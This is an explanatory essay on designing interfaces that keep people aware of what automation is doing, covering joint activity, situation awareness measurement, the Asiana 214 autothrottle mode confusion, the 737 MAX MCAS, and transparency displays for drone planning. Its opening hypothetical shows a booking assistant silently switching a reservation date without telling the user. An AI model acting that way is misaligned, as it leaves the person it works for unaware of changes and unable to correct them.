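# Designing interfaces that keep people informed of machine activity in joint human-AI work

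## What it means to keep people informed of machine activity

When a person and an automated system share a task, the person needs to know what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. The interface (the screens, sounds and controls between them) has to supply most of that information. Researchers have studied this problem for decades in cockpits and control rooms, and it now also arises in office software that acts on its own.

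Suppose the organiser of a small conference asks a software assistant to book rooms. She types one sentence, sees a green tick, and returns to her own work. The hotel has no rooms on Thursday, so the assistant switches to Friday without showing her the change. An hour later, still working from the Thursday plan, she phones a second hotel and reserves rooms there. Then she finds the Friday booking, takes it for a mistake and cancels it. The assistant was easy to operate, but because she didn't know about the change, she duplicated one piece of its work and undid another.

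Usability is how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily a person can use a product to reach a goal. This assistant would probably have done well in a usability test that covered only placing a request. The failure was in coordination, where each party adjusts its actions to what the other is doing and is about to do.

### Joint activity and the Basic Compact

Joint activity is work in which two or more agents, human or machine, depend on one another's actions to finish a task. The idea comes from Herbert Clark's analysis of conversation. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) extended it to relay races, highway traffic and football coaching. Their two criteria are that the parties intend to work together and that what each does depends on what the other does. Two musicians playing the same piece in different rooms do not meet the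 second criterion, and neither do two researchers who each write half a paper and join the halves at the end.

People who enter a joint activity make a usually unspoken agreement, which Klein and colleagues call a Basic Compact, to work together even when doing so interferes with their own short-term goals. They also agree to stay reasonably predictable, to repair misunderstandings when they notice them, and to tell the others before dropping out.

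The standard illustration is a convoy of two cars. Bob doesn't know the way home from a party and Alice does, so he follows her. If Alice has agreed to this, she slows down, stops weaving through traffic and avoids clever shortcuts. If a third person arranged the convoy and the two drivers never confirmed it with each other, things go wrong quickly. Bob sees Alice turn down a series of side streets, concludes that she is lost and gives up. Or Bob takes a wrong turn, and Alice concludes that he now knows his way and drives off. Bob can reach the wrong conclusion even with Alice's car in plain view, because he can see what she is doing without knowing what it means.

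Bob lacks common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that partners share and know they share. It includes what the partners brought with them, what has happened since they started, and where the work stands now. Klein and colleagues insist that partners have to keep testing and repairing common ground, because it decays as the work moves on. Common ground also lets partners communicate in few words, as when a relay runner shouts "stick" and the next runner knows everything she needs to.

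The "know they share" part of the definition matters for displays. During one Army exercise, a critical event appeared on a large screen that both the brigade commander and a member of his staff could see. The commander still called him to make sure he had noticed it, because the screen didn't show whether he had.

In 2004 members of the same research group also drew up ten challenges for engineers who want automation to work as a "team player". Four of them bear on what an interface displays:

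- **Status and intentions.** The machine's targets, state, capacities, changes and upcoming actions should be obvious to the people working with it.
- **Attention.** Important signals should reach people without a flood of low-level messages. Engineers usually reach for an alarm that sounds when some value crosses a threshold, but a fixed threshold tends to trip too early or too late.
- **Predictability.** People should be able to anticipate the machine's behaviour well enough to plan their own.
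- **Cost.** Coordination takes time and energy, and all parties should help to keep that cost down. Interface design is only part of the answer here.

A fifth challenge, that people must be able to redirect the machine, concerns controls more than displays. The remaining five have more to do with the machine's ability to model its human partners, interpret their signals, negotiate goals, plan collaboratively and honour a Basic Compact. The group held that no existing or near-future automation could enter fully into the kind of compact that people make with one another.

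### Observability, predictability and directability

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) reduce the requirements to two. Observability is the degree to which a person can see what a machine is doing and how that relates to the state of the task. Directability is the degree to which a person can redirect the machine while it works. They object that people blame the failures of joint human-machine systems on "human error", when many of these systems work only because resourceful operators make up for machines that give them too little information.

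Christoffersen and Woods counted knowledge of the machine's next action as part of observability. It is better treated separately as predictability, the degree to which a person can anticipate what the machine will do next, because a machine can be observable without being predictable. If the conference organiser has a live list of the assistant's actions, she will see the Friday booking the moment it happens, but she could not have guessed beforehand that a full hotel would lead to a change of date. A kitchen timer, by contrast, needs hardly any display because everyone knows what it will do. Making a machine cleverer can also make it less predictable, because the more a system adapts to its operator's habits, the harder it is for the operator to form stable expectations of it.

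Directability leans on the other two. A "stop" button is of little use to someone who learns of the change an hour late.

This conflicts with the common design ideal that good technology goes unnoticed. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) point out that the word "transparent" has two nearly opposite senses in this field. A surgeon operating through a remote-controlled robot may want to see through the machine as if it were not there, while a person supervising an agent needs to see into it. A display that is transparent in the second sense discloses a system's goals, reasoning, expected results or uncertainty. One influential model sorts such disclosures into three levels.

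Support for observability, predictability and directability as a set comes more from argument and accident reports than from experiments. Van de Merwe and colleagues searched the literature up to January 2021 for controlled studies of transparency in safety-critical work and found 17, none of which tested the design model based on those three properties.

### Norman's argument about feedback

Much of the argument from accident reports comes from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, which appeared in print in 1990, Norman (1989) argued that the real defect was poor feedback to the people in charge, rather than the "overautomation" that people were blaming for accidents in high-risk industries. He said the automation was fine when conditions were normal.

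Two of his cases involve autopilots. In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot countered the resulting pull to the right until it could correct no further. By then the crew had no time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control, and it was severely damaged. In the other case, from a 1987 report to NASA, an airliner was losing fuel from one wing while the autopilot kept it level despite the growing imbalance. The second officer happened to notice an odd fuel reading and mentioned it without knowing what it meant. This prompted the captain to look around the cockpit, and he saw that the control wheel was cocked to one side.

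Norman suggests imagining that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. To the captain, this is also automation. But a first officer who had to keep turning the wheel further would probably have mentioned it, and the crew would have started looking for the cause much earlier.

His third case removes the machine altogether. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, perhaps dead of a heart attack, during the approach. The first officer made nearly all the required callouts and got no reply, but this captain rarely replied to anybody, so the silence carried no information. United Airlines had earlier run simulator trials in which captains feigned a subtle incapacitation, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground. Automation played no part in either, and the crews were still out of the loop. (The case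 cuts the other way as well. It is a reminder that the talkative first officer of the thought experiment is a well-trained crew member on a good day.)

The information was technically available in all of these cases. The autopilots turned the same control wheel that the pilots used, in full view of everyone in the cockpit. When Norman took part in an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a Boeing 727 simulator, the second officer missed the wheel again, even though he had read the report of the original incident. So observability has to mean more than having a cue somewhere in the room.

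He thought designers leave feedback out mostly because the automation doesn't need it. An engineer building a device to hold an aircraft level has finished when the aircraft stays level. His remedy was to make automation either less intelligent or more so, because it was good enough to take over but too limited to handle every abnormality or to comment on its own work as a colleague would. Any competent programmer could write a warning for excessive wheel correction, but nobody knew how to write one that would detect the next, slightly different anomaly and report it without irritating the crew with constant warnings.

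Norman wanted the "more intelligent" machines in that remedy to be better both at the task and at reporting on it. A machine can get much better at the task without getting any better at reporting, and Johnson and Vera (2019) argue that the more intelligent a system is, the more collaborative skill it needs.

A second difficulty is that feedback doesn't help someone who has stopped looking. When Norman returned to the subject to discuss automated cars, he emphasized complacency. He argued that automation is most dangerous when it is almost complete, because its supervisors learn to expect it to work. Complacency is a different problem from poor feedback, and a better display only partly fixes it.

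### Situation awareness and how researchers measure it

Researchers usually assess whether a display keeps people informed by measuring their situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. A pilot who sees that the fuel level in one tank is dropping has reached the first level. Realising that the tank must be leaking, because no engine is drawing on it, is the second, and working out how long the aircraft can stay balanced is the third.

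Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) pooled 14 systematic reviews in *Measuring Situation Awareness* and counted 38 instruments for measuring situation awareness. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) has the most evidence behind it. The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment and asks the participant what is going on, what it means and what will happen next, then scores the answers against those of experts who know the full scenario. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the simulation instead keeps running while the experimenter asks one question at a time and records how quickly and accurately the participant answers.

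When theory predicted a difference in awareness, SAGAT detected one 85.5 percent of the time across 152 studies, compared with 64 percent for SPAM. In the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, it did so 94 percent of the time. These results are somewhat weaker evidence than they seem because they depend on the predictions being right. Evidence of SAGAT's reliability is also limited. In one study that included nursing students, its internal consistency ranged from poor to acceptable.

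Asking people to rate their own awareness is much easier than probing it, but it is a much worse measure. Most studies that Moens and colleagues cover found no significant correlation between self-ratings and the probe methods. The ratings seem to follow confidence and workload, and people who have just done well tend to rate their awareness highly. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues review, a more transparent display improved awareness as measured by SAGAT but made no difference to self-ratings.

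Some critics doubt that situation awareness is a single thing that can be measured. One has called it just a label for a variety of mental processes, and others object that perceiving, understanding and projecting are too intertwined to score as separate levels. These are fair reasons not to treat a SAGAT score as a measurement of a single mental quantity. But the individual SAGAT questions still have right and wrong answers, and scoring those is often sufficient for judging a display.

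The experimenter's choice of probe questions matters a great deal, because questions that deal only with the outside world don't measure awareness of the machine. The 747's crew might have answered every question about altitude, speed and weather correctly and still not have known how hard the autopilot was working. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, treats awareness of an AI system as a separate need, covering the system's status, its current and projected performance and the information it has. People could learn once which jobs belonged to older automation, but when responsibilities shift between person and machine during a task, they have to keep that knowledge up to date.

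The National Academies committee also treats "common ground" as another name for shared situation awareness and prefers the latter term, partly because it comes with well-developed measures. The preference is understandable, but it leaves out whether each person knows what the other knows. The brigade commander and his staff member could have given identical answers to every question about the event on the screen, and the commander would still have needed to make his call.

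### Awareness, workload and joint performance

Workload is the mental effort that a task demands of a person, and researchers usually measure it with rating scales or by performance on a second task. Joint performance is the quality and speed of the result that person and machine produce together. Several findings provide evidence against measuring only workload, joint performance or awareness and inferring the other two.

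Awareness and workload respond to different design choices. In a 2004 experiment by David Kaber and Endsley, which the National Academies committee cites, the level of automation mainly affected people's awareness, while the share of time they spent under automated rather than manual control mainly affected their workload.

Good performance can also hide poor awareness while the automation is working. More automation generally improves results and reduces workload in normal operation, but leaves people less able to take over when it fails. The 747 flew acceptably until the autopilot reached the limit of its control authority, so a performance score taken a minute earlier would not have revealed the problem.

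Greater awareness also does not reliably lead to better performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. In sport, where physical ability matters a great deal, SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance. Moens and colleagues therefore reject using performance as a proxy for awareness, because too many other factors affect performance.

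A display that informs people also gives them more to take in, but only two of the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues review found that greater transparency raised workload. In one of those, the increase came mainly from the "physical" part of the rating scale. The experimenters concluded that the display had given people more text to read, and that participants may have counted reading as physical demand.

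## Airline cockpits: automation that changes mode unnoticed

A mode is a state of an automated system that determines how it behaves and responds to commands. An airliner's flight guidance system typically has more than 20 modes, so pulling back the same lever can have quite different results at different points in a flight. A pilot who loses track of the mode may also wait for the automation to do something it is no longer set up to do. This happened on Asiana Airlines flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013 although the autothrottle was working and the display labeled its mode correctly.

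### How modes change

Pilots select modes with buttons on a control panel, where they also set targets such as speed and altitude. According to a diagram in AeroSafety World (2008), the selections feed into mode logic, which determines how the computer calculates the pitch and roll the aircraft needs. The results go to the autopilot, which moves the control surfaces, and to the flight director, a set of bars on the display that guide a pilot flying by hand.

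The autothrottle moves the thrust levers and has modes of its own. Three of the Boeing 777's matter here:

- In SPD (speed) mode, it adjusts thrust to keep the aircraft at a target airspeed.
- In THR (thrust) mode, it sets the thrust for a climb or descent.
- In HOLD mode, its motors have no power, and the levers stay wherever the pilot leaves them.

An aircraft's speed depends on its pitch as well as its thrust. In SPD mode, the autothrottle controls the speed. In a climb or descent, the autopilot often controls it instead by raising or lowering the nose. A pilot therefore has to know the modes of both systems to know which one is controlling the speed.

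Some mode changes follow a command at once, some follow it later, and some are side effects of a command to another system. All three kinds occurred on Asiana Airlines Flight 214 before it crashed. Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* reproduces the timeline from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). During the descent, a pilot pressed a button to make the aircraft follow the localizer, a radio beam aligned with the runway. This only armed the mode, and the autopilot switched to it 41 seconds later, when the aircraft reached the beam. About a minute after that, the crew selected a new vertical mode for the autopilot, and the autothrottle changed from HOLD to SPD without anyone touching its controls.

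The crew can follow all this on the flight mode annunciator, a row of short text labels at the top of each pilot's primary flight display, which also shows airspeed and altitude. When the 777's autothrottle enters HOLD, a green box appears around the new label for ten seconds, and the label stays on after the box disappears.

The buttons that select a mode are in a different place from the labels that confirm it. Mumaw's talk for Boeing, *What's it doing now?* (2000), listed this separation as one reason pilots monitor the automation poorly. Hutchins's *The integrated mode management interface* had proposed a graphical interface for planning, selecting and anticipating modes.

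### Automation surprise

An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, trace it to an earlier gap between what the crew think the system is set up to do and what it is set up to do. Crews generally discover the gap when the aircraft behaves oddly, for example by flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than by reading the mode labels. By then they may have little time to recover.

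Woods and Sarter found that automation is most likely to surprise the crew when it acts without an immediately preceding command, the crew have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Norman also complained of weak feedback, but the first two conditions suggest that better feedback alone will not always be enough.

Their conclusions draw on surveys, incident reports, conversations with pilots and instructors, and simulator studies. One such study, by Sarter and Woods (1993) in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, was an experiment on pilots' understanding and awareness of the flight management system, a core part of cockpit automation. Looking back over this research in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, Sarter named pilots' failure to notice changes in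 the automation, particularly uncommanded ones, as a major problem.

According to Woods and Sarter, these coordination problems appear readily in full simulations and occasionally in ordinary flying, where they rarely have significant consequences. Accidents also require other factors, such as fatigue, weak crew coordination or an unusual approach, all of which were present on Flight 214.

### Asiana flight 214

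The pilot flying was a captain with 9,684 flight hours who was still training on the 777. The captain beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time, and a relief first officer was observing from a third seat. The weather was clear, but the radio signal that guides aircraft down to the runway at the correct angle was out of service, so the crew had to judge their descent without it.

Five nautical miles from the runway, they were about 400 feet too high. Following normal procedure, the trainee had just set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet, the height to which the aircraft would climb if they abandoned the landing. The NTSB concluded that he then tried to descend faster by selecting "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft to the selected altitude. Because that altitude was above them, the automation began a climb.

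The trainee reacted within about three seconds, disconnecting the autopilot and pulling the thrust levers back to idle. In this mode, overriding the levers by hand puts the autothrottle into HOLD, so he switched off automatic speed control without knowing it.

| Seconds before impact | What happened | Autothrottle label |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | The autopilot enters flight level change and begins a climb | SPD changes to THR |
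| 81 | The trainee disconnects the autopilot; the instructor lowers the flaps further | THR |
| 77 | The thrust levers reach idle | THR changes to HOLD, with a green box |
| 67 | The trainee's flight director goes off; the instructor's stays on | HOLD; the box disappears at about this time |
| 35 | The aircraft passes 500 feet at 137 knots, the target speed | HOLD |
| 27 | Speed falls below 132 knots, the reference speed for landing | HOLD |
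| 18 | The aircraft passes 200 feet at about 120 knots | HOLD |
| 11 | A low-speed alert sounds at 114 knots | HOLD |
| 7 | The instructor pushes the levers forward | HOLD, changing to THR two seconds later |

The aircraft hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died.

The crew were busy during the ten seconds the green box was on the display. The instructor said "flight director" and the trainee answered "check". The instructor said "speed", and the trainee named the target of 137 knots and set it on the panel. He then called for the flight directors to be switched off. None of the three men noticed the change to HOLD. The panel now showed the right speed, but neither the autopilot nor the autothrottle was maintaining it.

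HOLD would not have looked strange, either. The autothrottle had been in HOLD earlier in the same descent, when it was harmless because the autopilot was controlling speed through the aircraft's pitch. With the autopilot disconnected, the same label meant the pilot had to control the speed himself. To see the difference, he would have had to consider the label together with whether the autopilot was connected.

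The crew then lost a chance to recover through a small slip with a switch. By informal custom, Asiana crews on a visual approach turned both flight directors off, then turned the instructor's (or, on an ordinary flight, the monitoring pilot's) back on. The instructor switched off only the trainee's. If both had been off at the same time while the autopilot was disconnected, the autothrottle would have returned to SPD and maintained 137 knots. The NTSB, whose slides reconstruct the sequence, found nothing in the 777's manuals about cycling these switches. A pilot would have had little reason to expect that a switch for guidance bars could restore speed control.

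At 500 feet, where crews judge whether an approach is stable, the airspeed was exactly on target but falling. The engines were at about 24 percent of their maximum fan speed when they should have been at about 56 percent. A quick look at the airspeed would have wrongly reassured the crew.

By the time the low-speed alert sounded, the aircraft probably could no longer climb away. The instructor later recalled having seen 120 knots about seven seconds before the alert. It was designed to prevent stalls in cruise, when a crew has altitude to spare. The NTSB wanted an alert for approaches that would account for altitude and engine response time as well as airspeed.

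### What the pilots believed

The trainee told investigators that the autothrottle was always working. He believed that if a pilot moved the levers by hand, the autothrottle would resume controlling the speed when the pilot let go. He also expected it to add power automatically if the aircraft became too slow.

The 777 did have such a feature, which pilots called "wakeup". It engages the autothrottle when the speed stays below a threshold for one second, Cox explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management*. With flight 214's flap setting, the threshold was eight knots below the reference speed. But the feature doesn't work in HOLD. Cox, an NTSB investigator on the case, said it would otherwise probably have added thrust about 20 seconds before impact and might have prevented the accident, according to Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after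 Asiana crash*.

Other people who knew the aircraft well had the same misunderstanding. When investigators described the crew's sequence of actions to Asiana instructors, one said the autothrottle would stay in SPD and push the levers forward again, another didn't know what it would do, and two correctly predicted HOLD. A contract instructor who had taught in 777 simulators since 2006 did not learn of the missing speed protection until 2012. In a statement attached to the report, NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt described a US government test pilot with 500 hours in the 777 who was alarmed when a Boeing 787, which has essentially the same logic, failed to maintain its speed during a test flight.

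Seeing the label would therefore probably not have been enough. The trainee said it made no difference whether he had selected flight level change, because he was flying by hand and the autothrottle was always working. He could have read HOLD correctly and still not realised that he was now responsible for the speed.

William Bramble, another investigator, argued that the crew also paid less attention to the airspeed because they thought the autothrottle was controlling it. According to *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015), the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed and the trainee took at least 24.

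Asiana put much of the blame on the aircraft, arguing that the autothrottle logic was inconsistent and that the low-speed alert left too little time to recover (AIN, 2014). The NTSB named the crew's handling and monitoring as the probable cause. Its contributing factors included the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training described inadequately. Sumwalt dissented in part because he thought the trainee's false expectation had created the conditions for everything else.

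Cox found it hard to understand why nobody acted sooner. The day was sunny, the runway was in full view, and lights beside it showed that the aircraft was getting low, yet the instructor did not add power until 28 seconds after the speed fell below target. Whatever the autothrottle was doing, the crew's first job was to correct the speed and flight path. That is a fair standard for pilots, but it doesn't excuse the interface's design. The trainee responded within seconds when the levers moved and the nose rose, but nobody responded for more than a minute to HOLD, which produced no movement.

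### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Unlike the Asiana cockpit, which displayed a label that the crew missed, the MAX cockpit had no label or message to show when MCAS was active. Faulty sensor data triggered it on a Lion Air flight in 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in all.

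The crews had many other signals. In 2019 the NTSB expressed concern that Boeing's safety assessments had relied on assumptions about how pilots would recognise and respond to unintended MCAS operation, and that the accident crews had not responded as assumed. It also pointed to the effect of several simultaneous alarms and alerts. Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Urges Changes in Aircraft Design Assessments* (2019) describes the NTSB's seven recommendations, which asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to make design assessments account for how pilots respond to multiple alerts.

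More alerts would not necessarily have made MCAS more observable. A pilot can hear an airspeed warning and feel the controls shaking without learning that software is moving the tail. The 777 displayed a correct label, but it did not attract attention or convey the mode's consequences. On the MAX, the crew had to infer from the aircraft's behaviour that the software was acting at all.

### Looking without understanding

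Pilots can miss a mode change because they never look at the label, or because they look at it without working out what it means for the aircraft. Accident investigators usually can't tell which happened, but eye-tracking in a simulator can help distinguish the two.

Mumaw describes a study by NASA, the University of Illinois and Boeing in which 20 airline pilots each flew a one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The ten captains and ten first officers came from two US airlines and flew only that type of aircraft. The pilot in the other seat was working with the experimenters. Changes to the runway, altitude and speed forced the participants to reprogram the automation or recover a mode. The experimenters also changed the labels artificially, twice for the autopilot's pitch mode and once for the autothrottle, to see whether anyone would notice. Afterwards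 they tested how well each pilot understood the system.

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) found that the pilots monitored basic flight information, such as airspeed and altitude, much more than the mode labels. They often failed to check that the aircraft had entered the mode they selected, and they often missed automatic mode changes. In other cases they looked at a label but did not think it through far enough to understand what the aircraft would do.

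These two failures need different remedies. A brighter label or a vibration might help a pilot who hasn't looked, but one who has looked and not understood needs a more meaningful display, better knowledge of the system, or fewer modes to interpret.

Eye-tracking has its own limits as a measure of awareness. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, point out that people can look at an indication without becoming aware of what it means, and can be aware of information they haven't looked at directly. For example, a pilot may hear a colleague call out a mode or infer it from what the aircraft is doing.

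In a 2006 study, Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker found that airline crews used a variety of strategies to keep track of the autopilot and relied little on the mode labels. This suggests that the labels are a poor way of informing pilots, but a crew that didn't look at them may still have had some idea of what the autopilot was doing.

A second pilot doesn't necessarily double the monitoring, because two pilots looking at the same instrument at the same time can both miss the same label. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, used eye-tracking data from Boeing 737 crews to suggest that what investigators call inadequate monitoring may be partly due to both pilots monitoring in parallel.

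Simply telling pilots to look at the labels more would be risky. SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation* warns that attending to modes and their labels can distract a crew from the flight path. The Asiana crew needed to check their airspeed even more than the word HOLD.

### Cues that pilots can feel or see at the edge of vision

Pilots have to look directly at a text label to read it, and they already have a lot to look at during an approach. Sarter's laboratory therefore tested signals that pilots could notice while looking elsewhere.

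In two studies, instructor pilots flew a desktop simulator of a modern airliner. They had to detect uncommanded mode changes and other events, such as nearby traffic, while doing flying tasks of varying difficulty. Sometimes a mode change coincided with another event, so the experimenters could check whether a better cue for one thing made pilots worse at something else.

In *Good vibrations*, Sklar and Sarter (1999) used small vibrating devices on the wrist to signal mode changes to pilots. One group had the ordinary visual labels, one had only the vibrations, and one had both. The two groups with vibrations detected more mode changes and responded faster than the group with only visual labels. In the busiest condition, where pilots also had to manage the automation, the groups with vibrations detected almost all of the changes.

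Ohio State News' *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* reports that pilots with vibrating devices responded to one event in about two seconds, compared with five for pilots who had only visual cues. For most other events, they were about one second faster.

The other study, by Mark Nikolic and Sarter, tested two cues for peripheral vision: a more conspicuous version of the existing labels and a coloured strip along the bottom of both monitors. Both cues also improved detection, but less than the vibrations did, and pilots still missed many changes. A follow-up experiment suggested that this was partly because peripheral cues are much less effective against moving backgrounds of similar colours, which are common in modern cockpit displays.

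Neither kind of cue made the pilots worse at keeping to the flight path or at detecting other important events. This is the most encouraging result, because an alert that reveals mode changes would not be worth using if it made pilots miss traffic.

The cues also carried a little information about what had changed. Vibrations on the inner and outer wrist stood for two different mode changes, and the peripheral cues used different colours. Pilots misinterpreted 7 of the 168 changes in the tactile condition and one of the 576 in the peripheral conditions. The vibrations were better at getting attention, but pilots confused fewer of the changes they identified when the cues were coloured. However, telling two changes apart is much easier than keeping track of more than 20 modes, and these pilots knew that detecting mode changes was part of their task.

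Pilots also sometimes missed the vibrations when the arm wearing the device was busy, for instance with the aircraft's controls. On flight 214, the autothrottle entered HOLD just as the trainee was pulling back the thrust levers. The instructor had finished moving the flap lever about four seconds earlier, so he might have been more likely to feel a vibration, but he would still have needed to know what HOLD meant.

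Ordinary controls provide tactile cues too, if pilots fly in a way that preserves them. As an aircraft slows, the pilot normally has to pull harder to keep the nose up. After disconnecting the autopilot, the trainee never adjusted the trim, which relieves this force. Bramble pointed out that the trainee was already pulling with 15 or 20 pounds at the proper approach speed, so a few extra pounds were much less noticeable than if he had started from zero.

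### Training and simpler modes

Mumaw argued in 2000 that Boeing should improve training first because new cockpit displays would take longer to introduce. Boeing's research had found that pilots learned a limited set of procedures without an underlying model for predicting what the automation would do. Their training covered how to use a mode but not enough about why it existed or when to choose it. Better knowledge could also improve monitoring, because a pilot who expects a mode change knows when and where to look for it.

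The Asiana case strongly supports this argument. Boeing's manual was unclear about HOLD, the training slides didn't mention that HOLD disabled the wakeup feature, and the simulator demonstration of wakeup didn't show this exception. In its *Safety Recommendation* letter to the FAA (2014), the NTSB asked for improvements to 777 training, including a demonstration of when the autothrottle gives no protection against low speed.

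But a ground instructor who had run into the problem several times had already warned the trainee's class about it. He called it an "anomaly", although the system was working as designed, and the company's manuals never included his warning. The classroom warning evidently did not change the trainee's general belief that the autothrottle was always on.

Airlines can also teach only so much about the automation before a pilot starts flying passengers. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that the systems took longer to learn than the time they had, and that they taught some basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. In a 2012 study that Bramble cited, 60 percent of pilots said they had not felt fully comfortable with their understanding of the automation until they had flown regular services for about three months. They estimated that 42 percent of what they knew about it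 came from that experience. Bramble added that overreliance on automation is difficult to eliminate through practice and training.

Simplifying the modes would give pilots less to learn and monitor, but HOLD lets them adjust the thrust temporarily just by moving the levers. In older Boeing aircraft, they had to disconnect the autothrottle to do this. Boeing has defended the design on the principle that pilots should ultimately be in charge of the aircraft. A version that pushed the levers forward again whenever the pilot let go would be easier to explain, but pilots would find it harder to overrule.

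The NTSB said that simpler design and better training could both reduce this kind of error, but none of the experiments above compared them with better displays. Making the wakeup feature work in HOLD looks like the most dependable remedy for the failure on flight 214, because no one would have had to notice a label or remember an exception. It would not help with other confusing combinations of modes, so pilots still need displays they can understand and enough training to use them.

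### What the rules require

The US certification rule for cockpit equipment, 14 CFR 25.1302, dates from 2013, 18 years after the 777 entered service. It requires manufacturers to give the crew the information they need for their tasks in a clear and unambiguous form. Where safety depends on it, the crew must also be able to tell how their actions affect the aircraft and its systems. Equipment behaviour that matters to operating the aircraft must be "predictable and unambiguous", and the design must let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task.

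These requirements come close to observability, predictability and directability, but "predictable" is open to interpretation. An engineer with the logic diagram could have predicted exactly when the 777's autothrottle would enter HOLD, but several instructors could not. For the rule to protect crews, manufacturers have to test predictability with ordinarily trained pilots under the workload of a real approach. After the Asiana crash, the NTSB asked the FAA to conduct a special review of the 777's speed control and use the results to develop guidance that would help manufacturers make existing and future interfaces more intuitive.

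More broadly, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and intervene or stop it. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It does not apply directly to aircraft, which the EU regulates under separate aviation safety law.

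## Drone control, ships and power plants: displays that show the system's reasoning

The HOLD label on Asiana flight 214 was correct, but it didn't show why the mode had changed or that the aircraft would slow down. Designers of displays for drones, ships and power plants have tried to supply that kind of information. Much of the research concerns unmanned vehicles, because armed forces want one operator to supervise several of them at once. The operator can't plan every route by hand, so software recommends a plan, which the operator accepts or overrules.

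An operator can err by accepting a bad plan or by rejecting a good one. A display that merely makes operators more agreeable will lead them to accept more plans, both good and bad, so the most useful experiments count both kinds of error.

### The SAT model

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report from the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed a model of what a display should disclose about an automated system. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model has three levels:

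- Level 1 covers what the system is doing and intends to do, including its current state, goals, progress and proposed actions.
- Level 2 covers why, including the system's reasoning and the constraints and trade-offs that went into it.
- Level 3 covers what the system expects to happen, including the predicted results, the chance of success and the uncertainty of those predictions.

The SAT model's levels match Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, but a designer can leave one out, whereas each of Endsley's levels builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, noted that nobody had tested this.

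Suppose an operator wants photographs of a bridge, and the software recommends sending vehicle B even though vehicle A is closer. A Level 1 display shows a dashed line on the map from B to the bridge, along with B's speed and remaining fuel. The line becomes solid when she confirms the plan. The display shows her what the software recommends, but not why it chose B over A.

Level 2 adds the reasons. A vehicle's icon is larger the sooner the vehicle could arrive, and more opaque the better its equipment suits the job. A's icon is large but faint, because A would arrive first but has a poor camera. A shaded no-fly zone shows why B's route bends. A grid of small squares shows how much fuel the trip will use, and any squares below the refuelling limit turn red.

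At Level 3, the display adds that B should arrive in 12 minutes. A wide band around part of the route shows that fog makes this estimate uncertain, and a colour code marks the weather report as old. (Most of these devices come from prototypes and proposals that Chen and colleagues describe.)

Then headquarters says it only needs to know, as soon as possible, whether the bridge is still standing. The operator can see that the software chose B for its camera, which no longer matters, so she sends A. With only the Level 1 display, she could not have told whether the software had rejected A because of its camera, its fuel or a fault.

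The model covers predictability and directability, the other two properties that a team player needs, less fully. Level 3 predicts how a plan will turn out, which is different from helping the operator anticipate what the software will recommend next time. The 2014 version also covered only communication from the machine to the person. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) added directability by extending the model to communication in both directions, so that an operator could, for example, tell the software to ignore a constraint that didn't matter.

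Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency always to increase trust, since a person who learns that a system is unreliable should trust it less. The aim is for people to accept the system's advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The researchers did expect transparency to increase workload because operators have more to read, although a display can offset some of this by doing calculations for them.

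Uncertainty is the hardest part to display well. A rise in the chance of success from 95 to 99 percent looks small, but the same rise expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks like a fivefold increase. Chen and colleagues found no agreement in the literature on the best format. They suggested showing ranges or graphics instead of single probabilities, and training the people who would read them.

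### Accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones

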